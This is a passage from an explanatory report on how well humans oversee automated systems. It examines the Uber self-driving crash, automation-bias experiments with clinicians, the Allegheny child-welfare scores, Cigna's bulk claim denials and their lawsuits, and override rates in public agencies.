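In the autumn of 2017, Uber had also cut the number of operators in each test car from two to one. Previously, one operator had watched the road while the other recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber installed a tablet that made recording simpler and gave both jobs to the driver, which allowed it to run more cars. The driver now had to look away from the road to use the tablet. The second operator's main job had not been to watch the road, but the NTSB considered that this person could have spotted hazards and reminded the driver to pay attention, though a second person monitoring does not always catch what the first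 one misses.

### How long an attentive operator would have had

The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, when it was 243 feet away. Herzberg had just entered the lane next to the car's, where a driver scanning the road would normally have seen her. The NTSB calculated that the car needed 2.1 seconds to stop under full braking. That left the operator a little under 2 seconds to notice her and start braking, or 3.5 seconds if the operator had seen her as early as the radar did. The NTSB gives this window as 2 to 4 seconds.

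Subtracting the stopping time slightly understates the time the operator had to react, because a car covers less ground each second as it slows. Under full braking, the Volvo would have stopped in about 70 feet. That left the operator the other 173 feet, or about 2.7 seconds at 44 mph, to react. But when Vasquez looked up, the car was only about 60 feet from Herzberg, and even instant full braking would not have stopped it in time.

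Experiments on drivers who take back control suggest that 2 to 4 seconds is tight. In *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies and found an average of about 2.7 seconds. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) found that drivers in a simulator took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds when there was no urgency. Vasquez's own record fits these figures, since about 19 minutes before the crash she took control 3 seconds after an alert that the software was disengaging.

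Those times are generally measured from an alert. In Tempe, an attentive operator would have had to notice Herzberg unaided and then judge that the car was not going to brake. Uber expected operators to step in only when a collision was imminent, not just because the software had misclassified something. The tablet showed the route and the car's movement, but not whether the software had recognised a pedestrian. An operator who waited to see whether the car would slow down could have used up most of the available time. But Uber's operators were supposed to keep their hands near the wheel and a foot over the brake, which would have saved time. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its force. That seems right, although the operator would have had little time to spare.

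### How quickly attention falls

In Norman Mackworth's best-known experiment, from the 1940s, volunteers spent two hours watching a pointer move around a blank clock face in one-second steps and had to report its rare double steps. They missed about one in six during the first half-hour and about one in four after that. This decline is a standard example of the vigilance decrement.

Mackworth's volunteers had only one task, but participants in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) had several at once. They steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while an automated system looked after the engines, and they had to notice when that system failed. They detected about a third of the failures when the system's reliability was constant and about four-fifths when it varied. People who only had to monitor the engines caught nearly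 all the failures in both cases.

Vasquez had both steady automation and a competing task. She had completed the route 73 times with the software driving, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. Her phone, which she had put at the console, was streaming a television show. The NTSB found from the video that she was looking down towards the console for 34 percent of the time the car was moving. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds and came one lap before the crash, on the same stretch of road. In the last three minutes, she looked down 23 times.

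Learned carelessness, built up over dozens of uneventful trips, explains why she started the show better than the vigilance decrement does. Her account began streaming at 9:16 p.m., about three minutes before the car reached public roads, so her attention had not had time to fade.

### How Uber monitored its operators

Uber banned operators from using their phones and could check whether they complied, because each test car had a camera facing the operator. Managers said they spot-checked the recordings, but the checks were infrequent and usually followed a report of a possible violation. Uber could not document how often it made them. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it identified 18 operators who had broken the phone rule, dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash. She had received a performance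 award a few months earlier for professionalism, collaboration and initiative.

Uber stopped road testing after the crash and resumed in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. It put two people in each car again. A new camera system sounded a chime if the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds, and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber limited time in that seat to 4 hours per shift and required a break after 2. Previously, operators could drive for up to 10 hours and had to take a break after 4.5.

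Uber also changed the software to remove the one-second delay, allow hard braking to soften an unavoidable impact, keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, and include jaywalking as a possible path. In Uber's simulation, the new software began braking more than 4 seconds before the original impact and prevented the crash without the operator's help. The NTSB thought the organisational changes might bring the most long-term benefit. They included a separate safety department, which Uber had lacked at the time of the crash.

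### Misconduct or a predictable result

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the software because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It found that Uber contributed through inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and a lack of adequate measures against automation complacency, and it attributed all three to a poor safety culture. The other contributing factors it listed were Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and the Arizona transport department's insufficient oversight of testing.

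This ranking is not a legal judgment, since the NTSB does not assign blame and US law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages. Prosecutors had already said in March 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe* (2019). In September 2020, prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The offence was an "undesignated" felony, which the court could reduce to a misdemeanour if she completed probation.

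NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) gives both sides' arguments at sentencing. The prosecutor said that Vasquez "had one job and one job only", to watch the road. Her lawyers said she had been looking at a messaging program for Uber employees on her work phone, while the show played on her personal phone on the passenger seat. If so, the distraction came partly from her employer. But she had told investigators that she was using the tablet, and its logs show no such activity. Her lawyer also argued that a crash was inevitable once Uber had put her in the car alone.

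One NTSB member, Vice Chairman Bruce Landsberg, came close to agreeing. He wrote in a separate statement that the events were "predictable except for the exact time and place", although he also criticised Vasquez for using a phone when she knew the rule against it. Visual Expert, a website on human factors in accidents, calls the board's conclusions "highly surprising". The NTSB named one person's poor monitoring as the probable cause even though it had accepted that people are very poor at monitoring automation.

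The two readings are compatible. Vasquez could have put the phone away and watched the road, and Herzberg would probably have survived. Herzberg would probably also have survived if Uber had found a way to keep the Volvo's braking switched on, whatever Vasquez was doing. The design reading is more useful for preventing the next crash, because replacing Vasquez would have left the next operator with the same job, and Uber already had evidence from 18 other people that a rule against phones was not enough. But research on vigilance does not excuse an operator who sets up a television show before the drive begins.

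### Which of the four conditions failed

Vasquez had causal power for nearly the whole trip, because braking or turning the wheel would have switched off the software at once. By the time she looked up, she could no longer stop the car before it hit Herzberg, though earlier braking could have reduced its speed.

The operator lacked the intentions that oversight requires, since someone who starts a show before driving off does not intend to watch the road throughout. As a result, she also lacked epistemic access and did not see Herzberg until about a second before impact. Uber's design made this worse by giving her no warning until 0.2 seconds before impact.

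Self-control is harder to judge. The NTSB ruled out fatigue and impairment as factors, and nothing forced the operator to keep looking at the phone. She differs from the fleet supervisor Sterz and colleagues imagine, who is willing to do the job but whose mind wanders. Still, she might not have been able to stay attentive for a whole shift even if she had tried. Sterz and colleagues also suggest that operators who feel accountable may be more attentive and better motivated. Uber's cameras could have had that effect if operators had expected someone to review the recordings.

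### Remote staff for driverless cars

Some companies have since taken the operator out of the car. In February 2026, Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, had about 70 remote assistance staff on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles (Waymo, *Advice, not control*, 2026). That is about 43 vehicles per person, although not every vehicle is on the road at once. Herger (2026), in *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*, put the fleet at 4,000 to 4,500 by October, so the ratio may have changed.

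These workers do not watch the cars continuously. A car sends them a request for help in confusing situations, such as an unusual road closure, and its software can reject their advice. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that only a US-based team that handles crashes and other incidents could move a stopped vehicle. Other companies set different limits. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, an investigation of seven companies by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that Tesla's remote staff can drive a car at up to 10 mph.

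Nobody has to watch an uneventful road under this arrangement, which removes much of the vigilance problem, but the car must detect when it needs help. Uber's software registered an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. A signal between a Waymo car and a remote worker typically takes 0.15 seconds each way within the US and 0.25 seconds to centres abroad, and the worker then has to understand the scene. Remote staff could not have saved Herzberg, so the car has to handle such emergencies by itself. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, told Markey that if no remote worker answers, Aurora's driverless trucks should carry out a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway.

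Outsiders can't easily assess the workload of remote staff. Markey asked for the ratio of operators to vehicles, but Aurora did not give one. None of the seven companies would disclose how often their staff intervene, so 43 cars per person could be a light load or a heavy one. All seven said their software would ignore dangerous advice. But Markey's office points to an NTSB investigation of a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after a remote worker gave the car incorrect information.

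## Doctors and other reviewers given wrong advice by a machine

Rafaela Vasquez was not looking at the road when the software failed, but many operators do look at the machine's output and have years of training in the task. Radiologists who review a program's grading of mammograms are one example. To test whether expertise protects such reviewers from the machine's errors, researchers have deliberately given them wrong advice. Experts usually did worse when the advice was wrong, although some reviewers, including a group in a real workplace, rejected much of it.

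### What a monitoring aid did to 80 students

In the first of her NASA-funded experiments, Skitka had 80 students operate a simple flight simulator. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while watching gauges and a map. When a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point, they had to press the right button. Half the students had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. There were 100 events in just over an hour. The aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

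Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The students with the aid still gave more correct responses overall, 88.67 out of 100 against 83.68, because its prompts helped them with the ordinary events. A manager who compared only the totals would see the improvement but not the increase in missed unannounced events.

Skitka had told the students who used the aid that it could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right. On average, they still followed 3.92 of its six wrong instructions. They did so even though they underestimated the aid, guessing that about 82 percent of its instructions were correct when 94 percent were. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for watching made more errors of both kinds.

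### Heart sounds and a failing AI

Skitka's participants were undergraduates with a few minutes of practice. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues tested people with medical training in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (*npj Digital Medicine*, November 2026). The paper calls all 48 participants physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students, 19 were doctors still working under supervision, and only 11 were experienced.

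Each participant listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified them as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI system. The researchers told participants that the system had been 96 percent accurate in testing, but had set its answers to be right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the second ten, five of the third ten, and none of the last ten. In the last ten, the picture of the sound on the screen also came from a different recording than the audio, which gave participants another sign that something was wrong.

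Participants' accuracy fell from 81.5 percent in the first block to 58.3 percent in the last, where guessing would have scored 50 percent. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned without being asked that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 18 said they had noticed. The other 30 reported no decline, although the system had just given them ten wrong answers in a row.

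Half the participants had to give their own answer before they saw the AI's. Psychologists call this cognitive forcing, and it is meant to make people harder to sway by having them commit to a judgment first. In the last block, participants who judged first scored 52.1 percent, while those who saw the AI's answer first scored 64.6 percent. But the two groups did about equally well over the whole experiment, so the result is better evidence that judging first failed to help than that it does harm.

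Participants in the group that judged first were giving up correct answers after seeing the AI's. Their initial answers did not become significantly less accurate as the experiment went on, even with the mismatched pictures, but their final answers did. Their confidence in their own judgment fell sooner than their trust in the system. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96 percent led participants to doubt themselves when they disagreed with the system.

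These participants could enter any answer, and they knew enough medicine to classify most of the recordings. They did not know how reliable the machine was, which doctors do not learn in medical training. Experience made no difference, though with only 11 experienced doctors the trial could have missed a modest effect. Real malfunctions may also be slower and subtler than this one, or easier to notice because the doctor has the patient in the room.

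### How much experience helps

*Automation Bias in Mammography*, by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, looks more closely at experience. In the study, 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on the standard scale for how suspicious an image looks, and a supposed AI system suggested a grade for each one. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

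| Radiologists | Graded correctly when the suggestion was right | Graded correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists scored almost the same when the machine's suggestion was right. Experience mattered only when the suggestion was wrong, and even then the most experienced radiologists got more than half the grades wrong. A hospital that compared its staff on routine cases could easily miss the difference.

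The exact percentages probably don't carry over to a clinic. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that the AI was simulated. The radiologists had an AI suggestion for every mammogram, so the study does not show how well they would have done without one. The problem predates current AI. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) cites earlier research in which experienced physicians failed to overrule wrong advice on mammograms in 33 to 48 percent of cases.

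Experience gave much better protection in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a study in which nine readers looked for bulging arteries in brain scans. Of the scans on which the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated 63 percent as unremarkable when they worked alone, but 23 percent when they saw the alarm. Very experienced readers rated 63 percent as unremarkable both times. The evidence is weak, with about three readers at each level, but the result is plausible because a false alarm points to a particular spot, which a specialist can examine and recognise as a harmless variation.

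When the machine misses something, the specialist has no flagged finding to examine. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking study of radiologists. When the AI wrongly indicated that there was no cancer, the median share of cancers that readers found dropped from 71 to 39 percent, and they looked at those cases less. Expertise helps little with a part of the image that the expert has barely looked at. Skitka's students missed gauges for the same reason, though they could read them well.

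### Explanations that make wrong advice worse

If reviewers can't tell good advice from bad, an obvious remedy is to show them the reasons for the machine's advice. *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 220 US clinicians, most of them psychiatrists. They chose antidepressants for hypothetical patients, sometimes alone and sometimes with a simulated recommendation, which was wrong one time in three. Five specialists had rated each drug for each patient as a poor (0), fair (0.5) or best (1) choice.

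Clinicians scored an average of 0.357 on their own. Correct advice raised this to 0.384, a gain that was not statistically significant, and wrong advice lowered it to 0.299. Someone who always took the top recommendation would have scored 0.667, so the clinicians missed most of the benefit of the correct advice.

Some recommendations came with a list of four facts from the patient's history that had contributed to the prediction. When the recommendation was wrong, clinicians who saw this list scored 0.262, the lowest result in the study and significantly below what they scored alone. With explanations based on general prescribing rules, such as preferring a sedating drug for a patient with insomnia, they scored 0.327. The list may have lowered scores because a few facts about the patient make a recommendation look well founded but leave out the fact that counts against it. For example, one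 wrong recommendation was venlafaxine for a patient whose heart disease made it a poor choice.

The clinicians' confidence was nearly the same whether the advice was right, wrong or absent. So a hospital could not have found the bad decisions by asking them how sure they were.

Knowing more about the technology did not solve the problem either. Clinicians who described themselves as extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug 5 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for those with no familiarity. But greater familiarity was associated with slightly lower accuracy. Technical knowledge seems to have made these clinicians more sceptical of all advice, when most of it was good. They had little chance to do better, because the researchers presented each recommendation as coming from a different model, so nobody could learn which system to trust.

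A larger trial had a similar result for explanations. *From model failure to system harm* reports that systematically biased AI lowered the diagnostic accuracy of the trial's 457 clinicians by 11.3 percentage points, and that image-based explanations did not significantly protect them.

### Reviewers who knew that the AI discriminated

These experiments mostly test whether people can recognise a wrong answer, but the European Commission's Joint Research Centre also tested whether they would act on a warning. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much of a loan to pay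 back, and the professionals earned more if an applicant they chose had done well.

About a third of the professionals worked alone. Another third saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The rest saw grades from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers warned this last group that relying on the AI could lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were equally likely to follow either system, so the warning made no measurable difference. Neither system had much influence on any single choice. Even when the AI's overall grade for one applicant was two steps higher, the professionals picked that applicant only about 55 percent of the time. But across the whole group, this influence was enough to change who was chosen. Professionals who worked without an AI tended to favour women. Those who used the fair AI did not, and those who used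 the generic AI tended to discriminate against women. The professionals' own preferences about gender and nationality affected their choices as much with either AI as without one.

These overseers had the power to choose as they liked, and they knew about the bias. Of the four conditions for effective oversight, the one they most likely lacked was the intention to correct for it. The payment scheme gave them a reason not to correct for it, because most of them would have earned more by always following the AI, even the discriminatory one. Many employees are in a similar position. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, the professionals saw it as their role to represent their employer's perspective and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation.

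Hiring more skilled reviewers would not fix this. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends complementing fair AI with clear rules for overriding the system, continuous monitoring of outcomes, and data that shows decision-makers their own possible biases.

### Call workers who rejected wrong scores

Some reviewers have caught a machine's errors in a real job. Workers at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide whether a report of neglect or abuse needs an investigation. In August 2016 the county began showing them a risk score from 1 to 20, which a program calculated from public records. The cases rated riskiest carried a "mandatory" label, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to drop one.

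The county later discovered that a fault had distorted some of the scores, partly because the database wrongly returned zeros for information the program needed. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) worked out what the scores should have been and compared them with the workers' decisions.

The workers were good at spotting scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they sent almost 60 percent of those with a higher correct score for investigation, and about 30 percent of the rest. The investigations supported their decisions, as social workers went on to accept the family for services in more than half of the investigated cases that had been scored too low, against 15 percent of the others. When a case should have carried the mandatory label, the workers were about equally likely to send it for investigation no matter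 how low the displayed score was.

They did less well with scores that were too high. They sent 66 percent of all cases with a mandatory label for investigation, and 57 percent of those given the label in error. They may have been reluctant to drop a case because they needed a supervisor's approval, and because an unnecessary visit seemed the safer mistake. The 57 percent is not an error rate, because a family below the threshold can still need a visit, and the workers sent about 45 percent of all cases in the study for investigation. The comparison also uses the program's corrected score as its standard, and that score is only an estimate of the risk to a child. Many of the miscalculations were small.

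De-Arteaga and colleagues identify several things that probably helped the workers. The workers had heard the call, and they had learned to make these decisions before the score existed. They also had access to the county's records, which were correct even where the program had read a zero, and time to check them. The program gave them only a number, without the data behind it. The researchers think this could have helped or hurt, since a list of wrong inputs might have exposed the fault or might have discouraged workers from checking the original records. The researchers studied past decisions, so they could not test these factors separately.

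Independent information looks the most important of these, because a reviewer who has only the machine's input has less to check its output against. The participants in the heart-sound trial had little beyond the recording that the AI was supposed to have analysed, with no patient to examine and no other test results. But independent information does not help a reviewer who never looks at it. Skitka's students had accurate gauges in front of them and still followed wrong instructions, while a joystick task took up most of their attention. The hotline workers had to listen to the caller to do their job, so they heard evidence about the family whether or not they doubted the score.

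These staff had trained before the score was introduced, and De-Arteaga and colleagues leave open whether later recruits will have the same skill. Those recruits will have worked with the score from their first day and may never learn to read the records as their predecessors did. Bainbridge expected this loss of skill in automated plants.

### When a person improves on the machine

Schlicker and colleagues propose two definitions of successful oversight: the person and the AI together do better than the AI alone, or they do no worse than the person alone. Participants in the heart-sound study did worse than the AI in the first block and worse than unaided people in the other three.

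People with AI usually meet the easier standard of doing better than people alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments, measuring differences in standard deviations so that results from different tasks could be compared. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.23. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a larger update by the same group that also covers generative AI, puts the gain at 0.53 and the loss at 0.35.

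The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person lowered its performance by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one research project. The AI alone was right 73 percent of the time on both. People classifying pictures of birds were 81 percent accurate alone and 90 percent accurate with the AI. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews were 55 percent accurate alone and 69 percent accurate with the AI, so they would have done better to accept its answer every time. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine.

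This fits Bainbridge's argument about staff who must check a machine that decides better than they do. But average accuracy is an incomplete measure of oversight. A reviewer who wrongly changes five trivial outputs and stops one fatal one lowers average accuracy, but may still be well worth employing.

Reviewers can also lose accuracy by trusting a good system too little. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports on a study of 227 radiologists by Pranav Rajpurkar's team at Harvard. The AI outperformed 78 percent of them on a standard measure of accuracy, but its help did not improve their performance on average because they gave its output too little weight. Rajpurkar proposes letting the AI read the cases it is confident about and leaving the rest to clinicians, who would see its advice only when they were unsure. This would avoid many harmful overrides, but nobody would check the AI's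 confident readings for errors.

Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant benefit from explanations or from displaying the AI's confidence. In a press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), Dratsch had suggested displaying the AI's confidence and making users feel accountable for their decisions.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, think such aids may have failed because participants had no chance to learn from them. They found that only ten of the 74 papers in the 2024 analysis included conditions in which participants learned the correct answers as they went along. When people received explanations without this feedback, the person and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.31, but when people received both, the combination did better by 0.30. The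 positive result is uncertain, since it rests on 24 of the 370 measurements, and none of the studies varied feedback experimentally. Still, it makes sense that people need to find out when a machine was wrong before they can learn to recognise its mistakes.

Feedback of this kind is scarce in many jobs where the law requires oversight. A recruiter rarely learns how a rejected applicant would have performed, and a radiologist may hear of a missed cancer only months later, if at all. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study complained that without feedback they could not judge their own performance or the AI's. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers can detect a malfunction more easily than a busy doctor, because they can track a system's results across many patients.

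## Insurance doctors who signed off denials in bulk

Doctors at Cigna, one of the largest health insurers in the United States, reportedly approved a program's decisions without opening the patients' files, whereas a radiologist who checks a program's grades at least looks at each mammogram. ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, investigated the practice with The Capitol Forum and published *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* in March 2023. The reporters relied on internal documents and interviews with former Cigna staff.

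### How PxDx worked

Many US states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses to pay on medical grounds. Insurers employ doctors, called medical directors, to do this. A nurse usually screens the claim first. Former executives said that a denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so it cost Cigna less to pay for a cheap test than to check the claim.

Cigna's PxDx system, short for "procedure to diagnosis", made checking claims cheaper. Cigna drew up a list of tests and treatments and the diagnoses for which it would cover each one. Software compared the procedure code on a claim with the diagnosis code. Cigna paid matching claims automatically and sent the rest to medical directors, who signed the denials in batches. "We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor told ProPublica, adding that 50 denials took 10 seconds. Alan Muney, the former executive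 whose team created the list, said that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims.

Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The busiest doctor denied 121,000 in January and February. Two colleagues denied more than 80,000 and 63,000 in two months, so if all these figures cover the same period, three people signed most of the denials. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how many PxDx cases each had handled.

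One of the patients was Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, whose physician suspected that a lack of vitamin D was causing the pain in his bones. A blood test confirmed the deficiency, but Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill because the test was not "medically necessary". When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although a deficiency is hard to document without a test. An independent reviewer ruled for him seven months after the test. Cigna estimated in one document that only 5 percent of patients would appeal.

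### Cigna's reply

In *The Facts about Cigna Healthcare's Claims Review Process*, Cigna describes PxDx as simple sorting software that speeds up payments and uses no artificial intelligence. The company says it applies PxDx to about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, and only after treatment, so nobody goes without care. If a claim fails because of a wrong code, the patient's doctor can correct the code and resubmit the claim. Doctors in Cigna's network should not bill the patient for a refused claim.

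Cigna also says it automatically pays 94 percent of the claims that go through PxDx. If that held in early 2022, the 300,000 denials came from about 5 million claims. But the 94 percent measures how often the codes matched, not how carefully doctors reviewed the other 6 percent.

The company called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate in a court filing, the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025). It said that medical directors could approve a denial after reviewing the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and "other basic information submitted with the claim".

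That list doesn't include the patient's medical history. Even on Cigna's account, the doctors worked mainly from codes that the software had already compared, and a computer compares codes better than a person does. A doctor could have added a judgement about whether the patient needed the test, but only with the patient's records. Cigna's doctors had the training and authority to decide, but they lacked epistemic access because, unlike the hotline workers in Allegheny County, they had little independent information.

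Cigna's own defence supports this reading. The company told the court that its medical directors would overturn a denial on appeal if someone showed them that the test was necessary. So they needed the information, and under PxDx they got it only if the patient or the patient's doctor appealed.

### How many reviewers a system needs

At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 reviews take 100 hours, or two and a half working weeks for one person. At five minutes each, a modest assumption for opening a file and reading the relevant notes, they take 25,000 hours. A full-time doctor works about 340 hours in two months, so Cigna would have needed about 74 doctors doing nothing else for those two months.

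The same sum works for any system in which a person approves each output:

**reviewers needed = cases × minutes per case ÷ minutes available per reviewer**

For Cigna, that is 300,000 × 5 ÷ 20,400, or about 74 reviewers. But reviewers also attend meetings, take breaks and handle appeals. If they can spend 70 percent of their paid hours on reviews, the number rises to about 105. Cases also arrive unevenly, so if an office has just enough staff for an average week, its reviewers have to speed up in a busy one or let a backlog grow.

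An auditor can use the number of denials to calculate the most time a reviewer could have spent on each. If Cigna's busiest doctor had worked full-time on PxDx alone, 121,000 denials in two months would have left about 10 seconds for each. This maximum doesn't depend on the 1.2 seconds that Cigna disputes, but it does depend on the company spreadsheet that ProPublica saw, whose figures are total denials according to former Cigna doctors.

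In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list, and estimated that doing so would lead it to refuse 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. At, say, $200 an hour, five minutes of a doctor's time costs $17, so a quick look at a file already at hand would have used up only a small part of the saving. Requesting records and having a nurse screen them would have cost more, perhaps more than the test. In that case the insurer can pay the claim, as Cigna used to do for the nerve test, or ask the doctor's office to correct the code before it refuses anything.

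### The lawsuits

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Their insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it had kept the promise because doctors were the ones using the software. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected that argument in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). It held that Cigna could not reasonably read the plan as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". It added that doctors who spent an average of 1.2 seconds on a request could not even oversee the algorithm.

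This resembles the test in European data-protection law, under which a token reviewer does not count. At this stage of a lawsuit, a US court has to assume that the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so the court decided what would break the plan's terms but not what Cigna's doctors actually did. The court also dismissed the patients' claim for unpaid benefits. It found that three of the six named plaintiffs had not had their claims denied through PxDx, because Cigna sends a particular letter after a PxDx denial and had not sent one to them.

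By August 2026, two named plaintiffs remained and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). Both sides proposed a deadline of 29 October 2026 for the plaintiffs to ask to represent other patients as a class, and a deadline in March 2027 for the last written arguments on that question. An earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar lawsuit under way in Connecticut shares witnesses and evidence with this one.

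### What states have required since

California already allowed only a licensed health professional to refuse care as medically unnecessary. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024), in force since January 2025, specifies what that person must consider: the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's clinical history where applicable, and the patient's individual circumstances. It also bars software from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. The rule covers reviews after treatment and applies to any algorithm "or other software tool", so an insurer can't avoid it by showing that its program only matches codes. But the bill sets no minimum time for a review, so a regulator who suspects batch signing would have to prove it from the insurer's records.

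Other states differ in what they forbid. Nebraska prohibits insurers from using AI output as the *sole* basis for denying care as unnecessary, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026). An insurer might argue that a doctor's signature, however quick, means the AI was not the sole basis. The Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025) addresses bulk denials more directly, because it requires a medical director to review each denial individually. A summary from the Arizona House of Representatives adds that the director must exercise independent medical judgement and that the requirement starts on 1 July 2026. Texas goes furthest. The American Medical Association reports that an automated system there may not make an adverse decision even "partly", though insurers can still use one for administrative support. It is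 unclear whether sorting claims into a pile for denial counts as support or as part of the decision.

Becker's *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (2026) lists seven more state laws from this year, some of which should produce better evidence about how reviews work. According to RISE's *AI health insurance laws*, Washington now requires annual reporting on denials that involved AI, and insurers in Utah will have to publish their approval and denial statistics from January 2027.

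### Public agencies where staff could overrule the program

Bulk approval can happen without a profit motive. In 2014 Poland began using a program to sort unemployed people into three categories, which determined what help they could get. Counsellors at job centres could change the category, but did so in 0.58 percent of cases, according to *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz, 2015), a study for the Polish digital-rights group Panoptykon Foundation. The counsellors had heavy workloads and little time to consider each category, and some managers discouraged changes. Accepting the program's choice was also quicker and required no explanation. Poland abolished the system in 2019.

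Spanish police use a system called VioGén when someone reports violence by a partner or former partner. An officer fills in a questionnaire, and the program estimates the risk of further violence, which affects how much protection the police provide. Officers can raise the risk level if they think it is too low. In a 2022 external audit, the Éticas Foundation, which examines the social effects of algorithms, reported that officers kept the program's level in 95 percent of cases. Officers have usually spoken to the victim and may know things that the questionnaire leaves out, so in principle they are better placed to correct the program than Cigna's doctors were.

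Australia's Robodebt scheme averaged people's annual income, which gave wrong results for anyone whose earnings varied during the year. An employee who resisted the pressure to issue notices quickly and checked the calculation would still have missed the error, because the arithmetic was correct. To find it, the employee needed payslips or bank statements showing when the person had earned the money, and permission to question the method itself. More time per case would have achieved little while the method stayed the same.

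### What an override rate can show

These figures look damning, and the Polish one probably is. A short questionnaire is unlikely to put 99.4 percent of job seekers in the right category. But the conclusion depends on that guess about the program's accuracy. Imagine three offices that each process 10,000 outputs and override 1 percent of them:

| What happens | Outputs changed | Wrong decisions at the end |
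|---|---|---|
| The program makes 100 errors, and reviewers correct all of them | 100 | 0 |
| The program makes 1,000 errors, and reviewers correct 100 | 100 | 900 |
| The program makes 100 errors, and reviewers change 100 outputs at random | 100 | about 198 |

An auditor who knew only the override rate could not tell the perfect reviewers from the useless ones. In the last office, the reviewers do harm, since nearly all the outputs they change were right. Setting a target for overrides would lead to more changes, but not necessarily better ones.

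A low override rate also does not prove that reviewers are lazy, even when the program is often wrong. Violence is difficult to predict, and a police officer may be no better than VioGén at identifying which victims will be attacked again. If so, the officer can reasonably follow the program most of the time. The officer's review still adds little protection, but the fault lies in giving the officer that job without better information.

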